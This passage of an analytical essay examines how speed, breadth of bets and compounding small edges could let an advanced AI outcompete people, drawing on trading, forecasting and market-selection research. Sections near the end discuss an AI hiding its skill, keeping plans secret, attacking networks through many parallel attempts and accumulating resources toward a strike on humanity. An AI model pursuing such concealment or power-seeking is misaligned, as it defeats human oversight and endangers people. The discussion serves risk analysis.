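The average profit grows for about ten seconds, while the rest of the market catches up with the news, and then levels off. After 100 seconds it is only 0.51 ticks. Unpredictable price movements keep building up, so the winners lose money on more of the races. At ten seconds, the standard deviation of the profit is 4.17 ticks, which gives a single race an edge-to-noise ratio of only about 0.12. The winners have some foresight, but nearly all of its value lies within a few seconds.

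Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how strictly one defines a race. To calculate it, they assume that other countries' markets work much as London's did in 2015.

### Being fast and being faster

The London study shows who won each race, but not how much a firm's overall income depends on its speed. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues examined this in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), using records from the Swedish financial regulator. The records covered trades in 25 large Swedish stocks on every trading venue from 2010 to 2014 and identified the firm behind each trade. Sixteen of the firms were high-frequency traders.

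After another trader accepted one of a firm's standing offers, Baron and colleagues timed how long the firm took to make an active trade of its own in the same stock on the same venue. They defined the firm's latency as the time that only one in a thousand of its responses beat, and ranked the firms by latency every month.

| Latency rank | Estimated revenue per day (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|
| Outside the top five | 10,894 |
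| Second to fifth | 26,345 |
| Fastest | 50,984 |

After adjusting for differences such as how long firms held their shares, Baron and colleagues estimate that the fastest firm took in nearly five times as much as the slow ones, which were all still far faster than a typical investor. Once they accounted for a firm's speed rank, its absolute speed made no significant difference to its revenue. From 2010 to 2014, the fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10, but average revenue per firm showed no clear trend. Firms outside the top five did not get faster over those years, and Baron and colleagues suggest that many may not have been competing to be the fastest.

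The fastest firms earned more because they traded more, much as Firm X beat Firm Y to the shares without knowing anything more about them. Their profit per krona traded was not significantly higher. Speed also protected them when others traded against their standing offers. On those trades, the five fastest firms earned about half a basis point (0.005%) more than the slower firms, which roughly broke even.

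With only 16 firms, these estimates are imprecise, and the advantage of merely being in the top five was significant only at the 10% level. Fast firms may also have had better programmers or strategies. To separate speed from other strengths, Baron and colleagues looked at what happened when the Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection, in March 2011 and again in September 2012, to firms that kept computers in its data center. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down. Daily revenue rose from 9,537 to 52,770 kronor for the firms that moved up, and from 31,557 to 32,811 for those that moved down.

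This is a large effect, but Baron and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because it comes from only seven firms. Firms also chose whether to buy the faster connection, and those that did may have been improving in other ways. The firms that lost rank earned a higher return on their capital afterward, about 75% a year against 16%, so speed was not the only thing that made a firm profitable.

### One losing day in 1,278

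Virtu Financial, one of the 16 firms, has perhaps the best-known record in the industry. It lost money on only one of 1,278 trading days between January 2009 and February 2014, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014) it filed to sell shares to the public. Melin reported in *The Secret Success Sauce Inside Virtu Financial's S-1 Filing* that a later filing extended the record to one losing day in 1,485.

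Virtu's individual trades were much less reliable. In the first quarter of 2014, 49.6% of them made no profit. But Virtu made about 3.2 million trades a day, enough for tiny average gains to add up to a steady profit.

Virtu Financial describes itself as a market maker that doesn't bet on which way prices will go. It tries to offset each position with a matching one elsewhere, so that a rise or fall in the whole market hardly affects it. It also freezes any strategy whose revenue goes outside preset limits, even though this may cost it money in volatile markets. Latency races may not have produced most of its income, since it also earned the ordinary gap between buying and selling prices. But its record shows that a firm can profit almost every day from prices it doesn't try to forecast, even if nearly half of its trades fail.

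### Why the prize stays small

Virtu made its steady profits with 151 employees, earning about $182 million after all costs in 2013. This is a very good business, but it is nothing like control of the financial system, partly because being faster helps a firm win a race without increasing the amount it can win. Firm X can gain at most 3p on each of 1,000 shares, so it makes the same £30 whether it beats the market maker by eight microseconds or by a full second.

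Aquilina and colleagues' main estimate is that a firm that won every race in Britain would have collected about £60 million a year, or 42p for every £10,000 traded. In the Swedish stocks, the fastest firm's estimated revenue was only about $6,500 a day. Race winners also depend on slower traders for their profits. Slower traders can respond to repeated losses by offering fewer shares or worse prices, or by leaving the market, so a firm that took much more from them would soon have less profit available.

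Competition for speed uses up some of the profit. Suppose six equally fast firms share £60 million a year, so each gets £10 million. If one becomes slightly faster, it might take the whole amount, so it has reason to buy any upgrade that costs less than £50 million a year. If all six buy the upgrade, they are equally fast again, and each still gets £10 million but now has to pay for the upgrade.

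Something like this may have happened to GETCO, a large American trading firm whose accounts Baron and colleagues examined. Between 2009 and 2012, its trading revenue fell from $955 million to $527 million, while its spending on communications and data processing rose from about $43 million to $91 million. Not all of this spending was for speed, and the cost of competing hasn't eliminated the industry's profits. The five firms with public accounts kept between 27% and 65% of their trading revenue as profit.

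Speed can also multiply the damage from a mistake. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, another automated trading firm, sent a large number of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Knight needed emergency funding to survive, and agreed to merge with GETCO that December.

A fast trading firm can't keep growing by putting its profits back into the same races, because more capital doesn't create more stale prices. To gain power outside the market, it would have to buy things that others are willing to sell and that the law allows it to own. So even a firm that makes a profit almost every day may be no closer to a decisive strategic advantage.

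### A rule that removes the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed to end these races with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect all the orders that arrive during a short interval and match them together at a single price, instead of handling them one at a time.

Suppose exchange B holds an auction every tenth of a second. In the earlier example, the orders from Firms X and Y and the market maker's cancellation would almost certainly arrive during the same interval, so the market maker could withdraw its offer in time. If it didn't, the two firms would have to bid against each other for the shares, which would push the price up toward £10.05. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if it fell across the end of an interval, which would happen about one time in 10,000.

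Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a change like this would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, or by 7% to 42% under other definitions of a race. Several exchanges have proposed a milder measure, the speed bump, which briefly delays some orders. But Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms that profit from races have a strong incentive to keep the present rules.

The auction works because every order must pass through the exchange's computers and the differences in speed are tiny. A delay of a tenth of a second cancels a lead of a few microseconds without inconveniencing anyone much. The auction would have to stay open for weeks to cancel the lead of a system that could do a month of human analysis in an hour.

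### Record profits in 2026

Trading firms have become much richer since these studies. Hudson River Trading, a high-frequency firm, took in $11.4 billion from trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026). That is more than twice what Aquilina and colleagues estimated all the world's stock-market races were worth in a year. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the estimate was for 2018 and left out other assets, such as currencies and government bonds. Still, the gap is so large that most of the firm's revenue probably comes from something other than races for stale share prices.

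Davies (2026), in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, reports that Hudson River's revenue rose 74% in the first nine months of 2026. By late November, Citadel Securities, another large market maker, had already matched its record revenue for the whole of 2025. Davies attributes the boom to a market that moved up and down without going far in either direction. In such a market, market makers tend to buy when prices dip and sell when they recover, without having to forecast either move. "Quant" funds, which use algorithms to predict prices, did poorly over the same period.

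This contrast suggests that a firm can make money from noise by responding to it quickly. But only some kinds of noise are profitable. Davies notes that market makers suffer when there is little news, because few people trade, and when prices move a long way in one direction, because they end up on the wrong side of the move. The boom also rewarded firms that were not the fastest. Mok (2026), in *Equity revenues at largest US banks double*, reports that the largest American banks' revenue from equities rose to $27 billion.

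Leading firms also seem to be competing less on speed and more on the quality of their models. McMurray writes in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* that they used to invest mainly in special chips that reacted quickly, but now compete for the computing power to run machine learning. Jane Street, another large trading firm, has a data center in Texas and uses language models to find useful signals in messy material such as satellite images. Optiver and Hudson River Trading are building AI labs.

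Better models may become more valuable once rivals are nearly equal in speed, since no firm can send a signal faster than light. But the 2026 revenue figures don't show how much each firm earned from speed and how much from better predictions. They also don't show whether six firms still win most of the races, as they did in London in 2015.

### An AI that is fast at everything

People who think an AI could take over can reply that a trading system is fast at only one thing. A microwave link to Chicago is useless for designing a drug or breaking into a computer. An advanced AI might trade, design drugs and break into computers faster than people, and it could use its gains in one activity to make progress in others. For example, it could use trading profits to rent more computers for its research, which would speed that research up.

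This reply makes the small prize in any one market much less reassuring, but many limited prizes don't add up to world domination. A hundred prizes as large as worldwide latency arbitrage would bring in about $500 billion a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. For speed to be decisive, the AI would need at least one race whose prize is more than a fixed sum, such as control over something it can use to win further contests.

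Most activities also reward speed less than trading does. In a race to trade at a stale price, the first to arrive takes everything and knows the result at once, and the slower side has made a public offer that it can't withdraw in time. A government negotiating with a fast opponent can take longer to answer, and a company can refuse a deal it doesn't understand.

Computer security is closer to trading. When a software company announces a flaw, the owners of affected computers race to install the fix before attackers get in, much as a market maker races to update a stale price. But what an attacker can gain has no fixed limit, because an intruder may use one computer to reach many others, or steal passwords that still work after the flaw is fixed. Nobody can make every attacker wait until the owners have installed the fix, the way an exchange can make every trader wait for the next auction.

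## Wider attention and many actions at once

Virtu's steady profits depended on the number of trades it made as well as their speed, because good and bad luck largely canceled out over millions of trades. An AI might get the same benefit in slower activities by doing many of them at once.

An AI can have two separate advantages over people without forecasting any single event better. It can notice more opportunities, and it can act on more of them at the same time. Suppose 1,000 prediction markets are open this week and the prices in 20 of them are badly wrong. A person who needs four hours to study each market gets through about ten in a working week, and will probably find no bad prices. An AI that judges each market only as well as the person does, but studies all 1,000, will find many more. If it can place only one bet, it can choose the best one. If it can bet on all the bad prices it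 finds, its total winnings will also depend much less on luck.

Software can already spread its attention widely. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched the web for information about every company in the Russell 1000, an index of large American firms, and had made about 155,000 predictions by January 2026. Software can also act in many places more easily than people can. Gwern points out that producing a world-champion Go player requires selecting from millions of children and training for more than 15 years, whereas a Go program can be copied to another computer.

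### Grinold's law

In 1989, the investment researcher Richard Grinold published a formula for the value of placing many bets, known as the fundamental law of active management. Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, state it as

IR = IC × √N.

The information coefficient (IC) measures an investor's skill as the correlation between their forecasts and what happens. Breadth (N) is the number of independent bets they make in a given time. The information ratio (IR) is their average gain over the market from all the bets together, divided by the typical size of that gain's random variation.

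The square root comes from the way luck adds up. Suppose each bet gains e on average, with a standard deviation of s. The average gain from N bets is Ne. The variances of independent bets add, so the variance of the total is Ns² and its standard deviation is s√N. The edge-to-noise ratio of the total is therefore

Ne / (s√N) = (e/s)√N.

The expected gain grows in proportion to N, but the variation due to luck grows only with the square root of N. The ratio e/s for a single bet corresponds to skill.

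Someone who wins 51% of their one-dollar bets at even odds gains 2 cents a bet on average, with a standard deviation of almost exactly a dollar. After 100 bets, they expect to be $2 ahead, but luck typically moves the total by $10 either way. The ratio of expected gain to typical luck is 0.2, so they are ahead with probability Φ(0.2), or about 58% (counting a tie as half a win). After 10,000 bets, they expect to be $200 ahead and luck typically moves the total by $100, so the ratio is 2 and they are ahead with probability of about 98%.

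A bettor who wins 60% of the time has a ratio of about 0.2 on every bet, ten times as high, and needs only 100 bets to become equally safe. So more bets can make up for less skill, but someone with a tenth of the skill needs 100 times as many.

### A correlation of 0.01

Grinold's law assumes that the bets are independent. If each pair of bets has a correlation of r, the variance of the total also includes a term for every pair, and becomes Ns²(1 + (N − 1)r). The bets are then worth only as much as

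N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. As N grows, this number approaches 1/r. If r is only 0.01, even a million bets are worth no more than 100 independent ones. The table shows what this does to the bettor who wins 51% of the time.

| Number of bets | Chance of being ahead if bets are independent | Chance of being ahead if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 58% |
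| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 58% |

To see how such a small correlation can do so much damage, suppose the state of the economy moves the win rate on every bet up or down together, typically by 5 percentage points. This produces a correlation of 0.01. Over a million bets, the luck of individual bets nearly averages out, but the bettor still loses money whenever the economy pushes the shared win rate below 50%, which happens about 42% of the time.

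The 58% figure assumes that the total follows a bell curve, but a correlation of 0.01 can also come from rare occasions when all the bets lose together. Suppose this happens on about one occasion in 105, and that otherwise the bettor wins 51.5% of the bets. The average win rate and the correlation are still 51% and 0.01, but someone who places enough bets will be ahead about 99% of the time and lose everything they staked the rest of the time. A long winning record is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is safe from a rare shared disaster, like Knight Capital's software fault.

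Investors' results suggest that shared variation of some kind is common. Qian and Hua tested 60 strategies for picking American stocks on data from 1987 to 2003. They built the portfolios to have a standard deviation of 5% in annual returns, according to a standard risk model, but the actual figure averaged 7.7%. Qian and Hua attribute the difference to changes in skill over time, which help or hurt every bet in a portfolio at once. *The fundamental law of active management* (Ding and Martin, 2017) shows that if skill varies in this way, the information ratio has an upper limit however many stocks an investor adds.

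In *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?*, Polakow and Gebbie (2018) found that 41 heavily traded South African stocks contained at most eight independent sources of variation. They suggest that world commodity prices and the local currency moved many of the stocks together. They also argue that skill tends to fall as investors branch out, because someone who understands a South African manufacturer may know little about Chinese private equity. An AI that had learned about many industries might lose less skill by branching out, which would be an advantage in itself.

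### Copies that make the same mistakes

If an AI acts through copies of itself, the flaws of that one model may affect all their results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested whether copies correct each other when they work on the same question. Fifteen language models, each in teams of up to 30 copies, answered 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Averaging 30 answers cut the error by 1.7% in the median case, compared with the 74–79% expected if the copies' errors had been independent and unbiased. The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906, which made 30 copies worth about 1.1 independent ones. Three rounds of debate brought a team's answers much closer together but left the shared error unchanged.

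Mixing different models helps only to a limited extent, because their errors are correlated. In the same experiment, the correlation was 0.591, so 30 different models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found them worth about two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that another panel, of ten AI judges, was worth 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 model configurations were worth about 2.6, although the panel still did better than any of its members.

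Fortuna and Bertalanič used fairly small models, but better ones don't seem to make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

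These figures would greatly understate the value of copies that work on different tasks. If one copy misjudges an election in Nepal, another may still be right about the price of copper. The value of breadth depends on whether one copy's failure at its task makes failure at *other* tasks more likely, which none of these studies measured. We also cannot infer this from how similar the copies' forecasts are. *Signal Correlation, IC, and PnL Dependence* (Nunes, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the similarity of two investors' forecasts sets no limit on the correlation of their profits.

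Some errors do seem to carry over from one question to the next. All 15 models in the estimation experiment tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all three leaned toward "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. An AI could correct for a bias it knew about, but one it didn't know about would affect thousands of bets at once and could easily exceed an edge of one or two points.

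Human crowds share errors too. According to Spiro, the errors of different people on a forecasting question typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, a crowd of 30 is equivalent to about 4.4 independent people. That is four times the figure for 30 copies of one model in the estimation experiment, although the tasks were different. So on a single hard question, a varied group of people may gain more from adding members than an AI gains from adding copies, while the AI's advantage lies in covering more questions.

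### From $35 to $2 million on Kalshi

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported a case in which covering more questions seems to have been profitable. The founder of an AI forecasting startup said that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies him as Theo Summer, who later co-founded Preseen, and gives the amount as roughly $1.9 million. Agarwal invested in Preseen, so this isn't independent confirmation of the founder's account.

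Alexander believes the story, although he judged the best AI forecasters only about as accurate as the best people. His explanation is mostly about breadth. A skilled person may need several hours to find a market with a bad price and several more to decide what to bet. They can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do the same work on hundreds of markets every week.

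Rough arithmetic suggests that this is possible. Suppose each opportunity took a stake of $3,000 and returned an average profit of 10%, or $300. A profit of $2 million would require about 6,700 such bets, or a little over 220 a week for seven months. (The 10% is invented, and the stakes must have been much smaller at first, when each win mainly paid for larger bets.)

Luck is another possible explanation. A gambler with no edge has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. But if a million people tried, about 17 could succeed, and we would be much more likely to hear from them than from those who failed. Preseen's public results make pure luck less likely. Agarwal reports that Preseen's bot came first out of 164 in a FutureEval tournament in fall 2025 and later won a Metaculus contest on financial questions against human forecasters.

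Making more bets without an edge makes an overall loss more likely. Someone who wins 49% of even-money bets has a 42% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, but only a 2% chance after 10,000. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for eight weeks. The models could trade every 15 to 45 minutes, and each lost between 16% and 31% of its stake. They lost only 1.1% on average on another exchange, Polymarket, where they could search all the markets for good bets instead of choosing from a fixed list. The wider choice may have helped, but they traded there for only half as long, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

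Summer's success also used up the opportunities that produced it. Alexander asked him whether he could multiply his money by the same factor in another seven months, which would have made him more than $100 billion. He said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what remained. More copies of his system would have found the same bad prices and bid against each other for them.

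### Where more copies add little

Grinold's law applies to goals where results add up, such as making money, because many small gains can offset many small losses. Other goals depend on a single event. If an AI's plan requires a particular rocket launch to succeed, a thousand copies of the AI can check the design, but there is still only one launch.

Some events that look indivisible are made of smaller parts. An election campaign can try to persuade each of a million voters separately, so its luck with individual voters largely cancels out. But a scandal in the last week will affect many voters at once, and extra canvassing can't average out that shared effect.

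Parallel action helps most when one success is enough. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into a network with any one method. With 100 independent methods, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500, it is over 99%. If copies of an AI all try the same method and tend to succeed or fail together, the chance stays near 1%.

The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. A hacker guessing passwords finds out when the network lets him in, but a legal adviser given 15 conflicting opinions may not know which to trust. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of them. A majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

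Actions can interfere with each other, too. If each of the attacker's 100 attempts has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, the chance that none of them does is only 0.6%. This matters most for an AI that has to keep its plans secret, because extra attempts raise the chance of discovery as well as the chance of success. In markets, actions interfere through prices. Many copies that buy the same share push its price up, and if they all sell together, they push it down. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes this kind of crowding among similar AI traders as a plausible risk but doesn't measure how often it happens.

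Having many copies can be a weakness when the same shock hits all of them at once. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which AI traders saw an estimate of a stock's true value. As AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. Ross and colleagues then showed all the AI traders the same false commentary, claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. This time, the price moved further from the true value as the share of AI traders rose, and when they made up the whole market, the average gap was five to seven times its baseline.

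Whoever wrote the false commentary would have had to fool only one model to fool every trader that ran on it. An AI could partly protect itself by using several different models. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and estimated that averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the variation that wasn't a response to the share's true value. More capable models behaved more alike.

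## How a small edge accumulates over repeated contests

A better forecaster with only one bet to place may easily lose it, but the same advantage can become overwhelming over a long series of bets. Gwern illustrates this with chess. Magnus Carlsen, who may be the strongest human player ever, had a peak rating of about 2882. Komodo, probably the best chess program in 2016, had a rating of 3358. Under the Elo system, which chess uses to compare players, someone rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

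1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Komodo's expected score against Carlsen is 0.94 per game. If Komodo won 94% of the games and lost the rest, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, because Carlsen would need to win at least three games.

This calculation treats the expected score as a chance of winning, but a draw in chess counts as half a point. A score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88% of the games and draws the rest. It would then fail to win a match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. So ignoring draws probably understates Komodo's chances.

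A score of 0.94 is a large edge. With a small edge, such as winning 55% of games with no draws, a player wins only 59% of five-game matches and about 84% of 101-game matches.

In chess, the loser of one game starts the next with a full set of pieces. An edge can grow much faster in contests where the winner of each round can use the winnings in the next.

### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast a small edge accumulates over repeated bets. He imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire before other people do and can still bet on them at even odds. The wire is noisy, so it gives the right result with probability q and the wrong one with probability p = 1 − q.

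The gambler's average winnings are highest if he bets everything he has every time, but one wrong message then ruins him. With q = 0.55, he has only a 1 in 395 chance of still having any money after ten bets. Suppose instead that he bets a fixed fraction f of his money. A win multiplies his money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so its logarithm grows on average by

q ln(1 + f) + p ln(1 − f)

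per bet. This is largest when f = q − p. If q is 0.55, he should bet 10% of his money each time. It will then grow by about 0.5% per bet and double about every 138 bets.

Kelly proved that, over an endless series of bets, this gambler will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The fastest rate at which his money can grow equals the rate at which the wire carries information, as communication engineers measure it. He can double his money on every bet if the wire is always right, but he gains nothing from it if it is right only half the time.

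The growth isn't smooth. According to Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, a gambler who follows Kelly's rule has about a 50% chance of losing half the original stake at some point, and a 10% chance of falling to a tenth of it. (Whether a challenger with small reserves could survive such losses is a separate problem.)

### Markets that reward the less mistaken

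Kelly's gambler bets at fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on what the other traders believe and how much money they have. Economists have long argued that markets move money toward people who make better decisions. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes a 1950 version of this argument by the economist Armen Alchian, who thought that what counted was a firm's position relative to its actual competitors. As in a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". His argument is very close to the reply that an AI only has to be better than humans.

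Later economists proved a version of the claim for traders. Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) showed that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous and drive the others out of the market. Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extended the result to a wide class of economies.

Suppose an event has a 55% chance of happening in each round. Ann believes the chance is 55%, and Ben believes it is 50%. Each starts with $100 and divides it between "yes" and "no" according to those beliefs, so Ann puts $55 on yes and $45 on no, while Ben puts $50 on each. They then split the $200 in proportion to how much each put on the outcome that occurred.

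If the event happens, Ann gets 55/105 of the money, or $104.76, and Ben gets $95.24. Ann now has 1.1 times as much as Ben. If it doesn't happen, she gets $94.74 and he gets $105.26, so she has 0.9 times as much. In every later round, the ratio of their wealth is again multiplied by 1.1 or 0.9. The average change in its logarithm is

0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050,

which is the same 0.5% growth rate as for Kelly's gambler. Luck changes the logarithm by much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 per round. After n rounds, the edge-to-noise ratio is therefore about 0.05√n. For Ann to have a 95% chance of being ahead, this must reach 1.645, which takes about 1,075 rounds.

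| Rounds | Median ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's | Chance that Ann is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 69% |
| 138 | 2.0 | 72% |
| 500 | 12 | 87% |
| 1,075 | 218 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 22,000 | 99% |

Completing 1,075 rounds takes more than a millennium at one round a year, but about 26 hours at a thousand rounds a day. An AI with shorter decision cycles could therefore turn a small forecasting edge into a large lead within a human lifetime, or even a week, if each round gave it a new chance to bet.

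The number of rounds also depends heavily on the size of the edge. If Ben believed 52.5%, half as far from the truth, Ann would need about 4,300 rounds, four times as many. Thorp compares two games with player edges of 1.0% and 1.1%. After two million bets on each, there is still a 16% chance that the worse game has paid more. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) concludes from realistic figures that markets eliminate mistaken investors, but the process is "excessively slow".

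In Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with nearly all the wealth, even if every trader is mistaken. Suppose Ann puts the probability of an event at 60% and Ben puts it at 45%. If Ann's estimate is wrong but closer to the truth than Ben's, she still wins in the long run, and the market price settles at her mistaken 60%.

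### What the results assume

These results hold only if traders can bet on everything they disagree about, all traders save the same share of their wealth, no new traders arrive with new money, and the rules governing events stay the same.

Economists call a market complete if it satisfies the first of these conditions. Blume and Easley give an example of an incomplete market in which the more accurate trader loses. Two investors start with equal wealth and can buy only one asset, which will double their money each round. One knows this, but the other expects it to triple their money. The optimist therefore saves more, and the accurate investor has no way to bet against the mistake. After ten rounds, the accurate investor holds less than 2% of their combined wealth.

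Saving can also outweigh accuracy in a complete market. Suppose Ann reinvests 95% of her wealth each round and Ben reinvests 95.5%. Ben's extra saving is worth slightly more than 0.5% a round, which more than offsets Ann's edge, so he will eventually own nearly everything. This could favor an AI, since it might have little to spend money on except gaining more resources. Its wealth could then grow faster than that of equally good human forecasters who had to pay for food and housing.

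*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a market in which traders occasionally die and newcomers with naive beliefs replace them. With this turnover, the market no longer favors accurate traders, people disagree forever, and some become very rich because their bold bets happened to succeed. The model also makes the odds depend on public opinion, so newcomers aren't the only obstacle to learning. But short lives do matter. If Ann and Ben play once a year for 40 years, Ann has only a slightly better than even chance of finishing ahead. An AI could avoid this problem if each new version inherited the money and knowledge of the last.

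A change in the rules can turn an advantage into a handicap. If the probability of the event fell to 45% and Ann kept believing it was 55%, she would lose ground to Ben three times as fast as she had gained it, so a lead that took 1,000 rounds to build would disappear in about 333.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares several kinds of learners, including Bayesians, who start with a set of hypotheses and update the probability of each as evidence arrives. A Bayesian whose set includes the truth drives slower learners out of the market, but a single change in the odds can undo this success. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, 55% and 45%, and thinks them equally likely at first. After 1,000 rounds in which the event happened 550 times, the evidence favors 55% by about 500 million to one. If the true probability then falls to 45%, the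 evidence takes about 1,000 more rounds to balance again, and by then the lead over Ben is long gone.

Easley and colleagues describe a Bayesian method that avoids this weakness. It keeps the probability of every hypothesis from getting too close to zero, so the learner can revise its beliefs sooner.

### What stops accumulation

Even a forecaster who keeps the edge may be limited in how much he can bet on it. Kelly considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, he gains a steady ten cents a week on average, so if he began with $10, he will have about $110 after 1,000 weeks. If he could instead bet 10% of his money each time, it would tend to grow exponentially, and the median result would be about $1,500.

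Real markets can impose similar limits. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether traders who followed statistical election models could have beaten Kalshi's prices. No model made a profit on the presidential contests, which attracted more than $200 million. One model clearly profited on races for the House of Representatives, but those markets had opened only six days earlier and held less than a thousandth of the money in Kalshi's election markets. The House sample was too small to rule out a bad week for Kalshi's traders, but the result fits the idea that easy profits remain mainly in markets where there is little money to win.

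Rivals can also imitate the winner. If Ben adopts Ann's forecasts after 100 rounds, she typically keeps a lead of 1.7 to 1, but it stops growing. Ben could also protect his wealth without knowing Ann's forecasts or improving his own, by dividing his money according to the market's odds. In this market, anyone who does that neither gains nor loses, whatever happens. A country under attack doesn't have this option, because accepting the attacker's forecasts wouldn't protect it from the attack.

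Imitation has to be fast enough for the imitator to catch up. Blume and Easley suggest that in a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they trade, while in financial markets trading may be much faster than learning. If Ben takes a month to discover what Ann is doing, he can still catch up in a contest held once a year, but he will be too late in one with a thousand rounds a day.

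Redistribution can stop a lead from growing even if nobody learns anything. Suppose a government takes 1% of each trader's wealth after every round and divides the proceeds equally between them. Ann will typically hold about 60% of the money, however long they play. The tax has such a large effect because her edge is only 0.5% a round. It would affect someone much less if their wealth grew by 10% a round relative to Ben's.

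Losers may also change the rules or refuse to play. Frequent batch auctions, for example, would remove most of the advantage of being a few microseconds faster. Thorp recalls testing a sports-betting system with $50,000 and choosing someone who would look like a novice to other bettors to place the bets. Presumably, they would have been less willing to bet against a known expert. An AI might have to hide its skill to keep finding opponents.

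The gains from one round may not carry over to the next. A party that wins an election by a landslide has to win those votes again next time, though it may use its time in office to raise money or change the voting system. Scientific knowledge carries over better, but rivals can use it too once someone publishes it. A lead grows fastest when the winner can reinvest the gains and keep them from everyone else.

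### One contest or many

In a single round, Ann has only a 55% chance of finishing ahead of Ben. The best way to play one round may also differ from the best way to play many. Thorp points out that if there is only one bet, anyone who stakes more than Kelly's fraction will beat a gambler who follows Kelly's rule whenever the bet wins, which is more than half the time. If a gambler must multiply their money 1,024-fold in ten even-money bets, Kelly's rule is certain to fail. Only staking everything every time can succeed, and with a 55% chance of winning each bet, it works about once in 400 attempts.

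A secret strike against humanity would be more like the single bet. An AI that failed might never get another chance, so the averaging that makes a small edge reliable over thousands of rounds wouldn't help it. It would need a very large advantage in that one contest, or it would have to accept a high risk of failure.

An AI could first try to build its advantage by winning many ordinary contests, such as trading, selling software or doing research, and using the proceeds to acquire computers and influence. This would take time, during which people could copy its methods, tax its profits or stop doing business with it, but only if they noticed what it was doing and could act before the contests ended.

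## The paradox of skill and when noise equalizes competitors

People who copy a winner's methods can stop it from winning consistently just by coming close to its skill, because luck decides most contests between nearly equal competitors. If this happened to an AI and its rivals, noise could make their results similar even though all of them had become extremely capable.

### The vanished .400 hitter

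The best-known example comes from baseball. A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts that end in a hit, so an average of .400 means a hit in 40% of them. In nine of the thirty seasons from 1901 to 1930, at least one player hit .400 or better. Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941, and nobody in the American or National League has reached .400 since.

Some fans think the old players were better or tried harder. Others blame changes that made hitting more difficult, such as night games and fresh pitchers late in the game. In *Losing the Edge*, the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould treated the best batting averages as one end of a range and asked whether the whole range had shrunk. For each season, he compared the league average with the averages of the five best and five worst regular players. The best five were 91 points (thousandths) above the league average in the nineteenth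 century, 81 points above it from 1901 to 1930, and 69 points above it over the next five decades. The gap between the worst five and the league average also shrank, from 71 points to the mid-30s, before widening to the 40s in the 1970s.

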